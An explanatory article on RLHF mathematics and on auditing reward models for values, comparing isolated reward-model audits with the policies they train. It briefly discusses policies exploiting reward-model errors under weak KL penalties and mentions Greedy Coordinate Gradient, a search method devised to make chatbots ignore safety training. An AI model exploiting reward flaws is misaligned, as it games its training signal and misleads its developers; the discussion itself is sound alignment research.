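# Auditing Reward Models for Values: What They Show and Miss About the Trained Language Model

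## How a reward model, a starting model and a KL penalty produce an aligned model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use it to train chatbots. During training, a language model writes far more answers than anyone could pay people to grade, so the reward model scores them instead, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT.

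What the finished model writes depends on the reward model's scores, the language model that training starts from, and the KL penalty for moving away from that start. Because the scores steer training, some researchers have begun to read them as a record of the finished model's values. If a reward model scores answers that name freedom as the highest good above answers that name loyalty, the finished chatbot presumably leans towards freedom too. That may be right, but the starting model already has leanings, and the penalty holds the finished model close to them. A few lines of algebra show how the three combine.

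### The steps of RLHF

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and then continues with text about state governors, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which was also trained with RLHF and related methods, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

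*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model already behaves like an assistant. In later training, the KL penalty usually measures how far the model has moved from this SFT model.

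Next, the contractors compare answers instead of writing them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. Comparing is also easier than grading. In early experiments reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. In the InstructGPT project, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so the data are a noisy record of what most of them preferred.

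Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from an SFT model. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and trained the network to output one number, r(x,y), for a prompt x and an answer y. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, so the reward model and the chatbot can be built from different language models.

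To get from comparisons to scores, the standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeler prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent and a gap of three gives 95. Training looks for the network weights that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. If y_w is the answer that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is

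loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

and training minimises its average over all pairs. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by three points costs 0.05. The same pair ranked wrongly by three points costs 3.05, so mistakes drive most of the learning.

This loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of zero has no meaning by itself and, strictly, neither does a comparison of scores across prompts. Developers set the zero point by hand. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that example answers written by the labelers averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on answers from the starting model.

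The Bradley–Terry model also puts everyone's preferences on one scale. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators differ from one another, and a single score cannot express either. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labelers from their training group only 72.4 percent of the time, and those of labelers outside it 69.6 percent. That is probably close to the best possible, given how often the labelers disagreed among themselves.

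The last stage is policy training. Researchers here call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage uses prompts but no human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts. Ziegler and colleagues ran the loop for two million answers.

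According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A released chatbot's behavior may therefore come partly from training that didn't use a model of human preferences.

### Why the penalty exists

If the algorithm only maximised the average score, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and stresses that it happens even if the reward has no flaws. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51 percent of labelers prefer one of two answers and the reward model reflects that faithfully. A policy that maximises reward alone then always gives the majority's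 answer.

A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, often ones that the SFT model wrote, and its scores may be worthless far outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues penalised distance from the starting model partly to keep the policy where the scores are valid. Ouyang and colleagues likewise wanted to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the labelers judged only whether a continuation was, for instance, positive and happy, so the team also relied on the penalty to preserve the starting model's ability to write coherently and stay on topic.

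The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw an answer from the policy, and work out how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference policy π_ref, the frozen starting model. Take the logarithm, and average over many draws:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the policy's distribution matches the starting model's and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In their sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. The tokens the policy chose were therefore typically about one and a half times as likely as under the starting model.

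KL divergence is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's answers, not the reference policy's. As a result, a policy gets a small penalty for narrowing the reference policy's range of answers and a large one for favoring answers the reference policy rarely gives. A policy that drops half of what the reference policy would have written, and keeps the rest in proportion, has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy produces once in a million.

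An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the formula is a sum over tokens. Trainers can therefore apply part of the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score once, at the end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual practice.

### The policy that maximises reward minus penalty

With the penalty in place, policy training maximises

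J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average E runs over answers from π, and β is the price, in reward points, of one nat of distance. Ziegler and colleagues already knew the exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in full. Fix a prompt x and move the penalty inside the average:

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

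Now define a new policy. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by whatever number Z(x) makes the total come to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Put this in place of r in the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

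J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z(x) is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π*, the KL-regularised optimum, is the one best policy. Zhang (2026) states the result in this form in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. It also follows from this form that a policy whose KL divergence from π* is d nats falls short of the best attainable J by β·d.

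Korbak and colleagues read the solution as Bayesian updating. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The role of the start is easiest to see in the odds between two answers, where Z(x) drops out:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = ( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) · exp( (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / β )

The odds of one answer over another after training equal their odds before training times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap between them. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training, however high its score. A very large β leaves the policy almost unchanged, and as β shrinks towards zero the policy approaches the collapsed policy that gives only top-scoring answers. Adding the same number to every score for one prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the Bradley–Terry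 loss.

### Direct preference optimisation

The expression for r in that derivation gives the reward in terms of the reference policy and the optimal policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used it to develop a training method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it takes a lot of compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. They therefore replaced each reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β·log(π/π_ref) and trained the policy directly on the labelers' comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

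The quantity β·log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. An auditor who can read the probabilities that a model gave to answers before and after training can use it to compute which answers the training favoured, even if the developer never trained a reward model or kept it private. Conversely, best-of-n sampling applies a reward model without training a policy, by keeping the highest-scoring of n answers.

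### Conventions for β

In the formulas here, β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Some papers put the coefficient on the reward instead, which reverses its meaning. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) writes the penalty's weight as α and uses β for another setting. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in their appendix and fold it into the scale of the reward. This loses no generality, because the optimum depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. For the same reason, a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 and 0.1 on their two summarisation tasks, with rewards of variance 1. The DPO experiments used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

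A paper may also report no fixed β. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target KL divergence. The model from which the divergence is measured can also vary. Zhang measures it from whichever recent version of the policy generated the training data, rather than from a frozen starting model. Such a penalty limits each step of training but does not by itself keep the policy close to the starting model.

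### Three meanings of "the model's values"

People who speak of a model's values may mean what the reward model scores highly. One can test this by comparing its scores for two answers that are as alike as possible, except that one names freedom as the highest good and the other names loyalty. They may instead mean what the trained policy tends to write when someone asks it for the highest good. Or they may mean what training changed, which here is whether the policy names freedom more often than its starting model did. None of these has to match what people in general value. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

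The three meanings can easily lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose the starting model nearly always names freedom, and the reward model scores freedom and loyalty equally. The trained policy will probably still name freedom, although the scores favour neither value and training did not change the preference. If the reward model slightly favours loyalty, training moves the policy towards loyalty, but the policy may still name freedom in most of its answers.

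At the KL-regularised optimum one equation ties the three together:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in reward divided by β equals the difference in how much training changed their log-probabilities. The policy's tendencies also depend on π_ref, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that a reference model can pass its bias on to the policy even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The equation also describes single answers under ideal training, whereas a trait such as naming freedom covers many answers, and real training may stop well short of the optimum.

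Still, a reward model is convenient to study. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists, among the benefits of a separate reward model, that researchers can evaluate it in isolation. Doing so takes far less compute than training a policy. When can researchers tell from the reward model's scores alone what the trained policy will write, or what training changed in the policy?

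## What an audit of the reward model alone measures, and the case for it

An isolated audit studies a reward model without training or sampling a policy. The auditor gives the reward model a prompt with various answers and compares the scores, or examines the model's activations. The most thorough example is *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). It scores every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and argues that a reward model shows values more directly than the finished chatbot does.

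### The argument for reading values in the reward model

The argument for auditing a reward model is that it learns from people's choices, so whatever it learned about their values must affect its scores. Christian and colleagues call reward models "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first benchmark for reward models, likewise presents evaluation as a way to find out which values these models contain.

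Developers then train the policy to write answers that score highly, so a preference in the scores should appear in the policy. Nadaf (2026) makes the boldest version of this claim in the paper on *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models. Nadaf writes that if the reward model has the wrong preferences, the policy inherits them exactly and often amplifies them.

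The case for auditing the reward model alone is that values are easiest to read there. The policy's answers are also shaped by other things, such as the KL penalty, which holds it near the starting model, and separate training to refuse some requests. Each answer is also a random draw, so a slight leaning shows only over many samples. Elle (2025) adds in *Reward Model Perspectives* that researchers who gave opinion surveys to language models got refusals, invalid answers and results that changed with the formatting of the prompt. A reward model scores any answer the auditor supplies, including one that the chatbot would refuse to write.

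The starting model's influence is part of the chatbot people use, but the argument for auditing the reward model alone treats it as noise that hides the values. A leaning that survives training is one of the chatbot's real tendencies, whatever the reward model's scores are.

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum makes this more precise. If the starting model gave every answer the same probability, the optimal policy would be proportional to exp(r/β), so for any β it would write higher-scoring answers more often. An isolated audit therefore describes the policy that ideal training would produce from a uniform starting model. Real starting models are far from uniform, if only because they favour grammatical text. For them, the scores and β determine only how far ideal training shifts the odds between answers, so the scores are better evidence of what training changes than of what the policy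 ends up writing.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Nine were in the top twenty and had 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion. Five developers had built the models from Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. The team tried every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, including words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of code, emoji and whitespace.

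Exhaustive search removes the auditor's choice of answers as a source of bias. It works only for very short answers, because Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers.

Two of the reward models came from the same developer, who publishes as Ray2333. Their highest-scoring words, counting only the best-scoring spelling of each, were these:

| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Score | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Score |
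|---|---|---|---|
| love | 4.59 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | love | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | life | 3.20 |
| wonder | 4.19 | connection | 2.97 |
| hope | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

"Sonder", coined in 2012, means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". Christian and colleagues see a more individualistic, active picture of value in that model and a more emotional, interdependent one in the Gemma-based model.

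The Llama-based model scored "loyalty" at 2.36, exactly one point below "freedom". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap predicts that a labeler would choose freedom over loyalty about 73 percent of the time. Its effect on training would depend on β. Ideal training would multiply the odds of freedom over loyalty by 2.7 if β were 1, and by about 22,000 if β were 0.1. The audit measures the gap but not β or the odds before training.

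The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence and atrocity, slurs, and profanity. The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. The team suspects that the first developer's data mix stressed harmlessness for the Gemma-based model and helpfulness for the Llama-based one. Both models also scored some terms for minority groups near the bottom.

These terms scored far below the typical irrelevant token, which matters because most nouns are poor answers to this question and would score low anyway. In each of the two models, a term for a minority group scored about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token. Christian and colleagues think the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves because such terms appear mostly in the rejected answers of the training data. Hate-speech detectors make a similar mistake when they flag harmless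 sentences that mention certain groups. The explanation is plausible, but the team couldn't confirm it because developers document their training data so poorly.

The effect on a chatbot is harder to judge. Hardly any chatbot would name a demographic group as the greatest thing ever, so the low score has almost no such answers to suppress on this prompt. The concern is that the penalty may carry over to ordinary sentences that mention these groups, which one-token answers can't test.

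Christian and colleagues also looked at the next-token probabilities of ten Gemma language models, to see whether these would have worked as well as reward scores. They found the probabilities messier, with words such as "The" and "A" high on many lists. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a reward model scores "The" as a complete answer, whereas a language model's probability for "The" covers every longer answer that begins with it. The lists were also not very messy, since four of the five instruction-tuned models (those with further training to act as assistants) gave "Love" the highest probability, as did the largest base model, Gemma 2 27B, before any training on human preferences. The team notes that a different prompt might have made the two kinds of list easier to compare.

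### Framing and word frequency

Christian and colleagues then asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, and compared the scores with a published list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). With the "greatest" prompt, the scores of eight of the ten models rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Nine models showed the same pattern with "best". With "worst", scores on average changed more steeply among negative words, though only five models showed this reversal individually.

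The team compares this with how people attend to the attractions when choosing between two holidays, but to the drawbacks when they must cancel one. A simpler explanation may be that a negative word does not answer a question about the best thing, so it hardly matters how negative it is. Either way, because labelers normally pick the better answer rather than the worse one, reward models may distinguish poorly among bad answers, where safety training needs them to be accurate.

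Some answers, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and many others, such as bits of code, scored badly on both. An auditor who asks only about the best thing therefore can't reverse those scores to work out what the model would reward as an answer about the worst.

Words that are more common in English also tended to get higher scores. This link was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in general, which alone could produce the link. After the team controlled for sentiment, it remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence is therefore weak for "best" and fairly strong for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that the tendency carries over from the base models, which learned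 to predict common words.

### Agreement with people and among reward models

If reward models distil human judgement, their rankings should resemble people's. Christian and colleagues tested this with data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia items (things, people or concepts) they rank higher. The site had then collected 1.8 million comparisons from 12,515 users, covering more than 7,000 items. The team used a prompt asking for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and had the reward models score each item as an answer.

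Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0, on average, for unrelated ones. The mean τ was 0.29 between people and reward models, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39, and 0.55 between pairs of reward models. Ignoring ties, a typical reward model therefore agreed with the website's users on about 64 percent of pairs and with another reward model on about 77 percent.

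People ranked "Universe" first, but the reward models ranked it about 320th on average and favoured items like "Unconditional love" and "Happiness". An entry on human sexual activity fell from 45th in the human ranking to around 5,900th in the models' ranking, and an entry naming a racial group fell from about 200th to around 6,600th. Agreement was even lower among the items that people ranked worst (τ was 0.08 for the bottom hundred and 0.19 for the top hundred).

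The 0.29 is an imperfect measure of how badly reward models represent people. EloEverything's users are not a representative sample, and they are not the labelers whose choices trained these models. Unlike the reward models, they also see pictures, and they answer a slightly different question. Labelers may also have seen many of the bottom-ranked items discussed only in requests for harmful text.

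The 0.55 matters more for auditing. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. An audit of one reward model is evidently a poor guide to another, even when both do well on the same benchmark. Part of the difference comes from the base models, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows in detail. So an auditor studying a particular chatbot needs the reward model used to train it, and Nadaf points out that outside researchers can't access the weights of the leading labs' proprietary reward models.

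### Searching for longer answers

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient and applied it to GRM-Gemma2-2B. Other researchers had devised the method to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from a string of tokens, uses the gradient of the score to guess which token swaps would raise the score, tries those swaps, and repeats. It can also search for the lowest score.

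On the "greatest" prompt, a three-token string made of two asterisks and the word "LIFE." scored 9.4, 4.9 points above the best single token. For "What is the best thing ever?", one top result was a jumble that contained "authentic Love" and ended "Cheers friend !". High-scoring answers about the worst thing ever often denied that there was an objectively worst thing. Strings of programming tokens scored lowest on both questions, and a term for a religious group appeared in low-scoring answers about both the greatest and the worst thing.

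Many of the high-scoring strings are ungrammatical, and the team remarks that this probably sets the reward model apart from the final chatbot. The formula for the optimum shows when the two would differ in this way. Suppose the starting model answers "LOVE" a million times as often as it writes the string with "LIFE." in it. With a β of 1, a 4.9-point advantage multiplies the string's odds by about 130, and the string stays very rare. With a β of 0.1, the same advantage multiplies them by about 10²¹, and the string would replace "LOVE" entirely. Such results are much more useful as warnings of what a policy might exploit under a weak penalty than as a record of what anyone values.

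### Whose opinions reward models share

Elle studied seven open reward models using two datasets that record participants' demographic groups. OpinionQA contains 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, and PRISM contains people's conversations with language models and their feedback on them.

For each question, Elle scored every answer option and converted the scores into a distribution by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The study then compared this distribution with the distribution of answers from all respondents or from one group. Alignment ranges from 0, when the two distributions are as far apart as possible, to 1, when they match.

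On PRISM, alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups, but the reward models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67 over all groups. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The reward models' distributions were closest to those of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

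This seems to conflict with another audit of reward models alone. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) found that reward models favour secular over traditional answers to the World Values Survey, including more liberal positions on abortion and homosexuality and less emphasis on obedience and national pride. The two audits used different questions, and the way Elle measures alignment may also explain some of the conflict. If a reward model scores the options similarly, the resulting distribution is nearly flat and will most resemble the answers of an evenly divided group. In line with this, groups with more extreme political views scored as poorly aligned.

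The scale of the scores also affects the result. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for three options give shares of 37, 33 and 30 percent. Multiplying the scores by ten leaves their order unchanged but changes the shares to 67, 24 and 9 percent. Some of the gap between 0.732 and 0.930 may therefore come from the scale on which the reward models score. Elle's distribution is the KL-regularised optimum for a starting model that picks all the options equally often, with a β of exactly 1.

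Elle argues that the relative results matter most, because any two reward models that rank answers the same way will lead to the same trained model. This is true of best-of-n sampling from a fixed policy, which uses only the ranking, but not of training with a KL penalty, where the size of each score gap affects the optimum.

Elle also tested for stereotypes, using two datasets built for testing language models. The reward models differed widely. Two tended to give stereotyped sentences their highest scores. Others showed no consistent preference, and one never gave its highest score to an answer that the information was insufficient. Elle then tried to steer the scores by putting a description of a person, such as "I was born as a female", before the question. This had little effect on most models, and the scores usually matched the target group better without it. Elle did not train any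 language model on these rewards and leaves that to future work.

### Looking inside the reward model

An auditor with access to the weights can also study what the reward model computes before the score. In most reward models, the network turns the prompt and answer into a long vector h, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of h's entries. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested what information h contains. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from h alone how human annotators had rated an answer's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

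On the easier version of the test, a baseline built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2 percent. A reward model that other developers trained from the same language model on a large set of preferences reached 79.6 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences, though none did best on all six ratings. But the four-point gain is modest, and five quite different reward models scored exactly 90.9 percent on complexity, which would make sense if their probes mostly guessed the more common label.

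More importantly for a study of values, a probe shows that information is present in h but not how the reward model uses it. A probe could detect harmfulness just as well in a reward model that gave high scores to harmful answers.

Unlike the other audits, this one includes a check on trained policies. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, from two language models and five amounts of preference data, and used each to train the same SFT model with PPO. For every rating, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the resulting policy's win rate against the SFT model was above 0.8. This is good evidence that a better reward model makes a better policy when everything else is equal. But they deliberately kept the starting model and training settings fixed, so the result does not show how well the probes would predict policies from other starting models. *RewardBench 2* (2025),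 a later benchmark, draws the more cautious conclusion that high accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on the training setup.

A sparse autoencoder can break the score down further. It is a second network that re-expresses the reward model's internal activations as a small number of active features. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and found features that people can interpret, including one that responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

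Finding that a feature or component contributes to the score does not show that it is needed. Nadaf tested this on two of the reward models that Christian and colleagues had audited. Because the score is a weighted sum, Nadaf could divide it exactly into contributions from the network's 64 attention and feed-forward parts. Nadaf then compared these contributions with the effect of replacing each part's activity on a preferred answer with its activity on a rejected one. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. In one case the largest contributions came from the last layers, while the replacements with the largest effects were in the first. Nadaf used only one pair of answers for each of three categories, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an explanation that lists the largest contributions may miss the parts that the score depends on.

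### The case against judging a reward by the policy it trains

Another argument for isolated audits is purely methodological. It comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which studied agents in simulated environments and predates most work on chatbots. The usual way to evaluate a learned reward was to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaved. That takes a lot of compute, and it can mislead whether the policy behaves well or badly. Bad behaviour, for example, may mean that the reward is wrong or that training failed to optimise a good reward.

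A policy can also behave well under a bad reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A, so testing its behavior doesn't expose the error. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst option. Inspecting the reward directly would have revealed the mistake.

Gleave and colleagues therefore developed a distance between two reward functions that requires no policy training, which they call EPIC. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. In RLHF, the equivalent would be a constant added to all the scores for one prompt. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of test situations. The distance is

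D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. The team also proved a limit on how much an agent loses, measured by the true reward R, if it optimises the learned reward instead:

loss ≤ 16·K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. K, which accounts for coverage, must be large enough that no situation comes up more than K times as often under either optimal policy as in the test set.

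In a maze experiment, a learned reward's distance from the true reward was a good predictor of how a policy trained on it would score. Policies trained on two learned rewards close to the true reward scored about −5.5, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. Policies trained on two distant rewards scored −27 and −31. The method that produced those two distant rewards had also trained a policy alongside each of them, and these policies scored about −5, so anyone judging the rewards by them would have approved both.

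The team then built a reward function to defeat their method. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. When the test situations came from an expert's routes through the maze, which never went near that spot, the distance was almost zero. With a mixture of expert and random movement, it rose to 0.40. A policy trained on this reward did very badly, scoring −30. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any test of a reward model's outputs is predictive only for the situations it includes.

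This coverage condition is hard to meet for chatbots. A test set of one-token answers contains no paragraphs, so no finite K exists for a policy that writes paragraphs, and the guarantee does not apply. Auditors also usually have no true reward to compare the reward model with. People disagree about what the greatest thing ever is, and the EloEverything ranking is at best a rough substitute.

The argument only justifies separating the reward from failures of training, and a starting model's leanings are not a failure of training. Casper and colleagues distinguish defining a target distribution from approximating it. In RLHF, the reward, the starting model and β together define the target. An auditor can set aside whether PPO reaches the target, as Gleave and colleagues recommend, and still need the starting model to know what the target is.

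### What Christian and colleagues leave open

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that studying reward models by themselves "abstracts from their operational role". They write that it remains unclear how the behaviours they found interact with pretrained models and KL constraints during RLHF. They single out the frequency effect for further work. If common words get higher scores and the starting model already favours them, training could make them more common still, which they suggest may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots. They trained no policies, so although their audit shows that GRM-Llama3.2-3B scores "freedom" one point above "loyalty", we don't know which of the two a chatbot trained on those scores would name.

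## Why one reward model yields different policies from different starting models

If a reward model scores "freedom" one point above "love", a chatbot trained on those scores may still not say "freedom", even under ideal training. The result also depends on β and on how often the starting model gives each answer.

### The same reward gap from two starting points

The one-point gap is close to a real one. In GRM-Llama3.2-3B, Christian and colleagues measured 3.36 for "freedom" and 2.28 for lower-case "love". (Upper-case "LOVE" scored 3.25, so capital letters affect this model's score almost as much as the choice between these two words.)

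Suppose that a starting model always answers with one of the two words and says "freedom" 10 percent of the time. Its odds of "freedom" over "love" are 1 to 9. Ideal training multiplies them by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1. The odds become 2.7 to 9, so the trained policy says "freedom" 23 percent of the time. Here are the results for other starting models and other values of β:

| Starting model says "freedom" | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
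|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

All nine cases use the same reward model, which scores "freedom" above "love", yet in five of them the trained policy usually outputs "love". If the starting model outputs "freedom" 10 percent of the time, "freedom" becomes the usual answer only if β is below 1/log 9, or about 0.46. If the starting model outputs it 1 percent of the time, β has to be below 0.22.

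The change in percentage points also depends on the starting share. With a β of 1, training adds 13 points to a starting share of 10 percent and 23 points to a share of 50 percent. In log-odds the change is exactly 1/β in both cases, so log-odds are the better unit for checking whether a reward model had its expected effect.

Opposite reward models can also produce the same policy. Suppose a developer wants a policy that outputs "freedom" half the time and "love" the other half. If the starting model outputs "freedom" 10 percent of the time, the reward for "freedom" must exceed the reward for "love" by β·log 9, or about 2.2β. If it outputs "freedom" 90 percent of the time, the reward for "love" must be higher by the same amount. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of reward as a correction, positive for answers that the reference policy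 gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. An audit of the reward models alone would find opposite values in them, although the resulting policies are identical.

When two answers have equal rewards, training doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities at any β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this for whole groups of equally rewarded answers. Ties are common in training on tasks with checkable answers, where every correct answer may earn the same reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) lists equal rewards, along with a weak penalty, among the common settings that tend to concentrate the optimal distribution.

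### What it takes to reach a rare answer

Some of the highest-scoring words in an exhaustive token search are ones a chatbot would hardly ever use. Suppose a starting model gives a common answer 90 percent of the time and a rare one once in ten million. A policy that always gave the common answer would be log(1/0.9), or 0.1 nats, from the starting model, and one that always gave the rare answer would be log(10⁷), or 16.1 nats, away. The penalty is β reward points per nat, so the rare answer has to score about 16β higher for the two policies to be equally good. The odds formula gives the same threshold, since an advantage of about 16β makes the two answers equally likely.

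If β is 1, an answer that starts with a probability of one in ten million must score 16 points higher than an answer that starts at 90 percent to become as likely. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, the scores of all the one-token answers to the "greatest thing ever" prompt span only about 14 points, so no one-token answer could close that gap, even if the common answer had the lowest score in the vocabulary.

With a β of 0.1 the threshold is 1.6 points, still large compared with the gaps at the top of the list. "Felicity", that model's second-best word, scored 0.125 points above lower-case "love". If the starting model said "love" 90 percent of the time and "felicity" once in ten million, ideal training would multiply the odds of "felicity" relative to "love" by 3.5, and the policy would say "felicity" about once in three million answers. The two words would be equally likely only if β were about 0.008.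 "Sonder" scored 0.125 points below lower-case "love", so training would make it rarer relative to "love" at any β. These starting probabilities are illustrative, but they show how a word can be near the top of an audit's list and almost never appear in the policy's answers.

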